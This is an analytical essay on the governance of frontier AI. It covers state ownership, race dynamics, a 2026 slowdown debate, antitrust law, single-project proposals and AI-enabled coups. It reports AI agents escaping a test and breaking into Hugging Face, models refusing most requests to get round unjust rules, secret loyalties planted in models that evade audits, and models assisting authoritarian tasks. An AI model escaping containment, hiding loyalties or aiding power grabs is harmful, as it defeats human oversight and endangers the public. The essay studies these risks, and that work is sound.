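David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI official, opposed Sanders's bill because he thought it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared a central government AI that could rewrite history, enforce political conformity and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

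Sacks's objection is about who controls what a model tells people, so its strength depends on how much voting power the government would have. It applies to Sanders's bill, under which political appointees would choose up to half of a company's directors and could justify many decisions on grounds of "public safety". The bill would require the commission to publish its votes, but the public would learn much less about what its directors said in private board meetings. The objection hardly applies to a 5 percent stake with no special powers.

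Ownership isn't necessary for fusion either, as the order against Fable 5 showed. If the government stopped all public investment, it would keep its other powers. Officials could still shape what models say, as Sacks worries, if they could put enough pressure on a company by other means.

### What a non-voting fund would fix

A fund with non-voting shares would answer most of Sacks's objection to ownership, because it would give officials no new way to choose directors or direct a model. It would also stop a president from using the fund's votes against a company that criticised him. But the fund would give the public no say in the companies' decisions, and gaining that say was one of the main reasons for public ownership.

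Giving the public non-voting shares would not remove the regulator's financial interest, since those shares lose just as much value when a release is delayed. Companies could also still buy leniency. The government would value a $70 billion gift of shares just as much without votes, and companies might find it easier to offer. Owning the shares could still encourage the government to rescue a failing company.

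Other rules could reduce these problems. Congress could require every large company to give the same percentage of its shares, leaving nothing to negotiate, and have them managed by someone who has no contact with the officials who test models. The fund could also hold shares in companies across the economy, so that any one AI company would matter less to it.

None of this would remove the public's own interest in the share price. Trump said that if the companies' success is shared with Americans, "they're going to like it better". A payment of $10 a year probably wouldn't change many people's minds about whether to halt a dangerous model, but $1,000 might.

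## Would one government-led project be safer than several companies?

Public ownership would not stop the companies from competing with one another. A company that spends six extra months testing a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't wait, and one of those rivals may release an equally dangerous model.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position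 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed.

The pressure is weaker for short delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public in 2026 while its revenue overtook OpenAI's. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a company can keep using a model for research while withholding it from customers, so neither case shows that a company could slow the research itself without falling behind its competitors.

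### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

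A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The other important number is μ. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and when it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

In the simplest version, teams choose their safety level before they know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the cut also makes its own victory less safe, which costs it *d* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

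*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Suppose there are two teams, and μ and *e* both equal 1. If both chose full safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5 percent of the time, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and in equilibrium both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect if both chose full safety. Neither team can raise its payoff by changing only its own safety level. For example, moving to 0.4 would reduce its payoff to 0.238, and moving to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.243.

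More teams make this worse. The table gives the probability of disaster under three sets of assumptions.

| Number of teams | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | Less enmity: μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | Skill matters more: μ = 4, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the number of teams has the same effect as halving their enmity, which matters for any plan to merge the American companies. Suppose five of them and one Chinese developer are racing, with μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5. The probability of disaster is 67 percent. Merging the five leaves two teams and lowers the probability to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a contest between nations and *e* rises to 1, the probability falls only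 to 50 percent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risk on average when they know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. This is partly because a leader who sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. The finding counts against plans for companies to share their progress with one another. It counts less against outside inspectors, who would report on safety practices.

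The model leaves out laws, spies and customers who reward safer products. Teams in it choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they learn. The model also counts only harm from the winner's AI, which makes a crowded race look safer than it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, and a company that was losing the race could have had the same accident.

The model also ignores who controls the AI, which makes a single team look too safe. It counts any working AI as a success, so a lone team carries no risk in the model even if it uses the AI to rule everyone else. The model can therefore help estimate the benefits of centralizing, but not the main drawback.

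### The slowdown debate of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

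Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research on strong models could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, while training continues.

His plan has three steps:

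1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A company can take this step alone. Doing so makes the second step more practical, because no company will hold back for long unless it can check that its rivals are also holding back.

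Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", since safety checks have significant costs. Elon Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. In all, leaders at four of the five big American developers supported some kind of slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) also describes the opposition. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "significant liability" for any harm already gives each company the incentive to go only as fast as it safely can. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. He has also said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

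Liability restrains companies where the harm is moderate and the victims can sue. It works poorly for the disasters Amodei described, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and may risk a loss that would bankrupt it several times over. Zuckerberg's view also conflicts with the statement his own chief scientist had signed in July, which said companies could not slow down alone.

Commercial interests explain some of these positions. Nvidia sells more chips when companies race. Meta was behind, and a slowdown for everyone might have kept it there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed the slowdown, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.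 Commercial interests don't explain every position, since Musk backed the plan even though his company xAI was also behind.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious violations, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to share a test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models would probably be legal. The kind of agreement that would do most to slow a race, such as one that nobody will train a stronger model before next summer, looks much more like an agreement to limit output.

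Companies can't count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not revisit that decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes a specialist who thinks this case may prevent officials from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

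Within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the leaders' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement and that a slowdown would give customers less for their money (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Endorsing an essay on social media is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to each other.

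Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Lawmakers had already considered the idea. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring joint work on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

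The administration was also unsympathetic. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies were asking for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

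These suspicions are reasonable, because companies that agree to spend less on the next model save a great deal of money while customers keep paying for the current one. But the companies may not need much of an exemption. Most of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed one, and many preferred official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber is a business lobby, though its contributors come from across the political spectrum. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. And an American waiver would not protect companies in Europe, where, as Constantin noted, they have nobody to ask for one.

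Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by making the slowdown compulsory. A company that delays a model until it passes a test required by statute is obeying the law and has made no agreement with its rivals. The statute would also bind Meta, which did not want to join a voluntary slowdown. But Trump ruled this out on 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord. According to Kinnard, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and promised that the government would not limit its development. In the autumn of 2026, the companies therefore had no permission to agree on a slowdown, and no law required one.

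### Proposals for a single project

A single project would remove the need for an agreement among American companies, because they would no longer be rivals. In the best-known forecast of such a project, *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought AI far beyond human ability would be too important militarily to leave with start-ups whose security could not keep out Chinese spies. He also thought a project with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety, whereas competing companies would risk falling behind if they did so.

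His deadline has not passed, so the forecast may still come true. He was right that officials would become alarmed and intervene in the companies' decisions, but so far they have done so through export orders, early access and a voluntary accord, and no researchers have moved to a government site. OpenAI and Anthropic have each become worth more than a trillion dollars, which makes a merger harder than it was in 2024. Trump's promise in September also makes a government project seem less likely, although another serious accident could change his mind.

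In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its leading recommendation. Despite its name, the program is closer to a large procurement scheme than to a secret government laboratory. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would stay separate, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The stated goal was "racing to and acquiring" AGI ahead of China. In the race model, this would leave the number of teams unchanged and probably raise the enmity between them, so the safety case for a single project barely applies to it.

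Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, makes a safety case for a joint project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, posted July 2025). He expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, with cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If only a few giant projects are possible, he would prefer one run jointly by American companies and allied governments to one run by a technology giant or by Washington alone. He thinks the joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening to other countries.

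Belfield would begin with a pilot project and increase investment according to how well it went. The partnership would later absorb the remaining frontier projects, and agreements with adversaries would come last. Governments and companies would join because membership would give them access to advanced chips.

Starting small would expose bad management before it became dangerous. But the existing companies would keep racing, with one more competitor, until the partnership absorbed them. Belfield concedes that building such institutions could take years or decades, whereas Amodei fears serious trouble within a year. The proposal also depends on progress continuing to require enormous computing power. If new methods let smaller groups catch up with less, controlling the largest cluster would no longer mean controlling the frontier.

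### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb resembles a national AI project. It needed vast industrial plants as well as scientists, and private companies built and ran many of the plants. DuPont, for example, operated the reactors that made plutonium. The project also depended on materials that few could obtain. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government could centralize frontier AI by controlling chips.

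Frontier AI differs greatly from the Manhattan Project in cost and customers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion today, and the government was its only possible customer. Spending on AI chips and data centres now approaches $1 trillion a year, so the industry spends as much as the Manhattan Project cost roughly every two weeks. Companies spend this much because hundreds of millions of people and businesses use their products. A government that moved the work to a secret site would have to either keep serving those users, which would make secrecy difficult, or cut them off.

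The Manhattan Project also had a clear end. In July 1945 its scientists exploded a test device in New Mexico and knew the design worked. An AI project has no equivalent moment, because each model can help build a better one. An AI model can also cause trouble during testing, whereas an atomic device did nothing until somebody set it off.

The Manhattan Project also failed to keep the bomb's design secret. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, among others, passed details to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Spies got into a guarded wartime laboratory, so putting AI research in one place would not guarantee its security. Much of the knowledge behind frontier models has already spread, and anyone can download models that trail the best by a few months.

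The most worrying lesson of the Manhattan Project is that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone. The project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The project had acquired money, momentum and other purposes. A national AI project might likewise build up a lead in order to slow down later, then find other reasons to keep going.

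### Comparing one project with several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the most systematic comparison in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They asked what would change if all Western work on AGI moved into one project working closely with the US government.

The clearest gain from a single project is less racing between Western developers. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also does some good by giving companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. In 2026, for example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators within a day, and Amazon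 reported a possible flaw in Fable 5.

A single project could make the race with China either safer or more dangerous. The larger the American lead, the longer the United States can stop for safety work before China catches up. So a single project that moved faster at first might be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI passes from human-level ability to far beyond it. But merging the companies' efforts might prompt China to centralize too, and then the lead would not grow. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. In September, Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot" when explaining why he would not hold the technology back.

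A single project would not necessarily be faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect that pooling everyone's computing power would speed it up, but that bureaucracy and having fewer independent groups trying out ideas would slow it down. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five big American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as OpenAI, the largest user. The leading companies have been increasing their computing power by up to four times a year, so pooling would put the project roughly a year ahead of where OpenAI would otherwise be. That is probably the most it could gain, because customers use much of the computing power and merging five rival companies could easily delay work by months.

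The number of projects also affects the risk of theft. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's lead disappears and so do the safeguards around the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign agencies might attack it earlier and harder. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralizing would probably do more to keep weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive to try. They also point out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND,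 the level needed to stop criminal gangs.

The strongest argument against a single project is the risk of concentrating power. With several companies, outsiders can buy advanced AI from whoever offers the best terms, and rival experts are in a position to notice misconduct. A single project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so everyone else could fall far behind it. It would also be closer to the government. Officials have limited time for AI developers, and "there's only one President", as Davidson and Hadshar put it, so a lone project would get all the attention that several companies now share. They fear that this closeness would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

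A government could design the project to soften these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project would follow such rules only as long as the people controlling it chose to, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had become enormously powerful. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that answered this convincingly.

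They conclude that centralizing is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. This conclusion is tentative, and they are more confident that nobody should be sure centralizing would be good.

### How the verdict could be wrong

The answer depends largely on how likely one thinks people are to lose control of AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the danger from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would cut this risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 percent, centralizing removes two points of risk and adds three, so it does harm. At 40 percent, it removes eight points and adds three. Under these assumptions, centralizing is safer only if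 the risk of losing control starts above 15 percent, and experts' estimates range from well below that figure to well above it.

Another reply is that they were too hopeful about regulation. They thought it "pretty feasible" to restrain the worst effects of racing between Western companies, though they admitted that good rules are hard to write for such a new field. Two years later, the United States has a voluntary accord and a president who promises not to limit development. If the alternative to a single project is several companies with almost no binding rules, the single project looks better than in their comparison.

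A single project might also be safer if only one very well-guarded site can keep out a determined state. Several companies would then have their model weights stolen, however strict the rules were. Davidson and Hadshar saw no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, but said they were not experts. China might also lack the chips to speed up in response to a merger of the American companies. The American lead would then grow, leaving more time for safety work.

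The most serious of these replies is that regulation could fail, because much of Davidson and Hadshar's argument assumes it would work. But this supports centralizing less than it first seems to, since, as they observe, a good single project and a well-regulated group of companies both depend on the government doing its job well. A government that cannot make five companies wait for a safety test may not make its own project wait either, especially if it founded the project to win a race. And if it ran the project badly, there would be no American company at the frontier to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative.

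## Could joining AI companies to the state make a seizure of power easier?

Davidson and Hadshar feared that a single project would help a small group seize power. This worry also applies, to a lesser degree, to any close partnership between a government and its AI companies. The group could be officers or company insiders who overthrow the government, or people already in office who use their position to escape elections, courts or the legislature in what political scientists call a self-coup. Since the end of the Cold War, elected leaders have ended more democracies than generals have.

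### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds got in their way, and many soldiers carried out their orders slowly. That gave 190 lawmakers time to enter the building and vote unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the outcome partly to soldiers and police who had done their duty half-heartedly.

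Officials and workers can also stop a coup. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and the German government fled. Civil servants ignored the new rulers, and the central bank refused them money. Workers went on strike across the country, and the coup collapsed within a week.

Refusal to obey orders can stop a seizure of power only if enough people refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the leadership replaced him and used other units. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of armed forces, draws on research that treats a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers decide whether to obey partly by watching for signs of who is in control and who has support.

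A plot to seize power has fewer chances to fail if obedient machines replace some of the people it needs. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If machines replace eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both obey is 64 percent. Real commanders influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

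Fear of punishment also restrains officials. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that American soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a president's order to assassinate a rival, whether or not the president could be prosecuted for giving it. Subordinates who obey risk prison. An AI agent has no such fear. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law for whoever directs them.

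Training AI to follow rules strictly would not fully replace a human conscience either. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust or absurd, that came from an illegitimate authority, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, although in most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. An AI clerk with these habits might enforce a cruel rule on everyone, including people a human clerk might quietly have spared.

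### Loyal models, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could let a small group seize power with little help from other people.

The simplest route to a seizure of power is AI that openly obeys whoever holds a particular office. If a military or civil service relied on such systems, its leader could get an unlawful order carried out without persuading anyone. Integration probably raises this risk. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier as a possible objector, though it does not require personal loyalty to anyone. A law requiring government AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether developers can make such obedience to law last.

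Someone with control over training might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve all its users but favours one person or group. *Extreme power concentration*, a review by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that such a model could pass the loyalty on to later models if it helped to build them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers have already put narrow secret loyalties into small test models, and that audits without access to the models' internals did not reliably find them.

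Joining AI companies to the state could reduce the danger from company insiders, because government specialists with access to the training process could look for tampering that customers would never see. But it could also put the same model into many agencies at once, so one undetected loyalty in that model would do far more damage. And if officials ordered a classified version, fewer outsiders could check what loyalties the officials had asked for.

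The third development is exclusive access to abilities that would help someone seize power, such as strategic planning or breaking into computer systems. Integration has its clearest effect here, because the government often wants early and privileged access from the partnership. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos is a mild example, because selected companies had the model too. Exclusive access would be much more dangerous if AI research sped up so much that a few months' lead became impossible to close.

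A company can also keep its best model to itself, so leaving the state out does not guarantee wide access. Integration might reduce the danger of a seizure of power if Congress, the courts and several agencies could all use the most advanced systems, but it would increase that danger if only the president's staff and the company could use them.

### A president, a company leader, or both

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a military power grab could come from foreign enemies, people at the companies that build military AI, or people already in political power. The two domestic groups start with nearly opposite advantages.

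| Who seizes power | What they already have | What they lack | What integration changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state | Armed forces, police, legal authority | Control over how models are trained | Officials get better access and more say over what a model will refuse |
| A company leader | The models, the chips and the staff who understand them | Soldiers, legal authority, a claim to rule | The company's models enter government, but inspectors may enter the company |
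| Both together | Almost everything above | A good reason to trust each other | Neither is still an independent check on the other |

Heads of state and company leaders both depend on supporters who can turn against them. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a head of state's supporters include generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, while a company leader's include the board and senior executives. OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed that a company's staff can matter even more than its board. Loyal AI would make both kinds of leader less dependent on the people around them.

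Today a head of state is a more plausible danger than a company leader, because a president who misuses AI already commands an army and people are in the habit of obeying him. A company leader would have to overcome the state's forces or gain control of the systems they use, which sounds far-fetched with current models. That could change if armed forces came to depend on AI from a few suppliers. 80,000 Hours observes that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

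A president and an AI company would need less technical progress to seize power together than either would need alone, since the company can already train models and would not have to defeat the army the president commands. The alliance could still fail if either partner betrayed the other, or if the company's researchers refused to help or warned the public. But if the government had been able to choose Anthropic's executives, the public might never have heard that anyone objected to the Pentagon's terms.

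The risk depends heavily on the kind of integration. A passive government stake like the one in Intel gives officials almost nothing they could use in a coup. Inspections by several independent bodies would probably lower the risk. The worst combination is exclusive access, secret changes to training and a chain of command that runs to one person.

### The slower route, with no plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence governments and companies most obviously by voting and choosing what to buy. But governments also serve their citizens because they need their work, taxes and military service. A state that wants engineers pays for schools, and an army drawn from the population is hard to turn against it. If AI supplied the work, revenue and force, governments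 would have less reason to serve people, even if elections continued.

Each step in handing decisions to AI could seem sensible at the time. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry hands work to AI because it is cheaper and faster. Competition between countries adds to the pressure. The companies that gain can then spend their money persuading politicians and the public to let the process continue.

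Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through state payments or their investments, but have less and less say over what the economy and the government do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under a state that can safely ignore them.

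In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when powerful actors adopt general AI and so lose their reasons to invest in people. They borrow the idea from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need its people to be productive. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to pump it.

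One way to watch for this is to track where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Drago and Laine would see the curse taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as those two depend on oil. Over four-fifths of US federal revenue still comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls.

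The history of oil states supports only part of the argument, because oil money allows rulers to neglect their people but does not always lead them to do so. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare how the two populations fared. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

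Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on the public when they feel threatened by it. If AI also makes protest easier to suppress, rulers would have less reason to spend. Norway is more encouraging, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and voters kept control of the money. The United States would also have working elections when AI wealth arrived. Retired people are another reason to doubt that a state would neglect people whose work it doesn't need. They do little paid work, yet governments spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. The reply is that pensioners have working relatives and live under institutions that other people's work sustains, so their example cannot show how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

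Workers could play a smaller role in the economy without becoming poor, at least at first. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of what an economy produces. If AI raises output by half and their share falls to 50 percent, total wages still rise by a quarter. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it studied, workers' share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so a technology that lowered it could raise pay. But the paper also warns of political danger, including to the stability of democracies, if workers own little of the capital.

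Integration affects the slow route mainly through money. A government that drew much of its tax revenue from a few AI companies would be as reluctant to restrict them as one that owned their shares. Yet it would need some power over the companies to share their profits with people who had lost their jobs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a version in which elections continue and candidates compete to offer voters the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The public accepts this because people are getting richer.

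### Which steps have evidence behind them?

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A seizure of power needs many people to cooperate | History, with many examples |
| Governments neglect people whose work and taxes they don't need | History, with mixed results |
| AI makes surveillance cheaper | Current use |
| AI models help with some requests to take power from others | Current tests |
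| A secret loyalty can escape an audit | Experiments on small models |
| AI can replace most soldiers, officials and workers | Forecast |
| One group gains a lead that nobody else can close | Forecast |

Surveillance is the step that has gone furthest in practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, and notes that several US police departments have used private companies' systems to predict crime. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent gives an example of how this could grow that involves no break-in or coup: the three largest AI companies gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which uses it to watch people.

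Governments are also adopting AI quickly. The US executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A tool that sorts emails counts the same in such a list as one used to decide who gets a benefit, so the total is weak evidence that officials have lost any of their power to refuse.

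Researchers have begun to test whether the models would refuse to help. In March 2026 Andrew Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios drawn from the history of authoritarian rule. He reports in *The Dictatorship Eval* that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But all five did almost everything asked when the task was routine work on software that already had a repressive purpose. This is worrying because most people who work for a repressive government also do small, routine tasks.

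Developers can improve these scores. Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, and *Free Systems trains Claude directly* reports that Opus 4.8 did better. The same article calls for new, secret scenarios, because a model trained on a test may do well on it without becoming more reluctant in other situations.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 24 American and Chinese models on more ordinary struggles for power, such as displacing a boss or taking over a rival's licence. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to take power from someone without gaining any, and 23.6 percent of requests to gain power at someone else's expense. That last rate rose from 13.8 percent when one person would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would.

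That overstates the danger in one way, because the requests didn't specify a method and the help may have been harmless or useless. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. Still, a coup that relied on AI would need only one capable, compliant model, and the models' average refusal rates across all request types ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent.

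Both studies test models that outsiders can use. Hall points out that these tests cannot show what the head of a company could do by changing the model, or what a government could do with special access. The coup argument is mainly about such insiders, and good test results should reassure us much less about them than about ordinary users.

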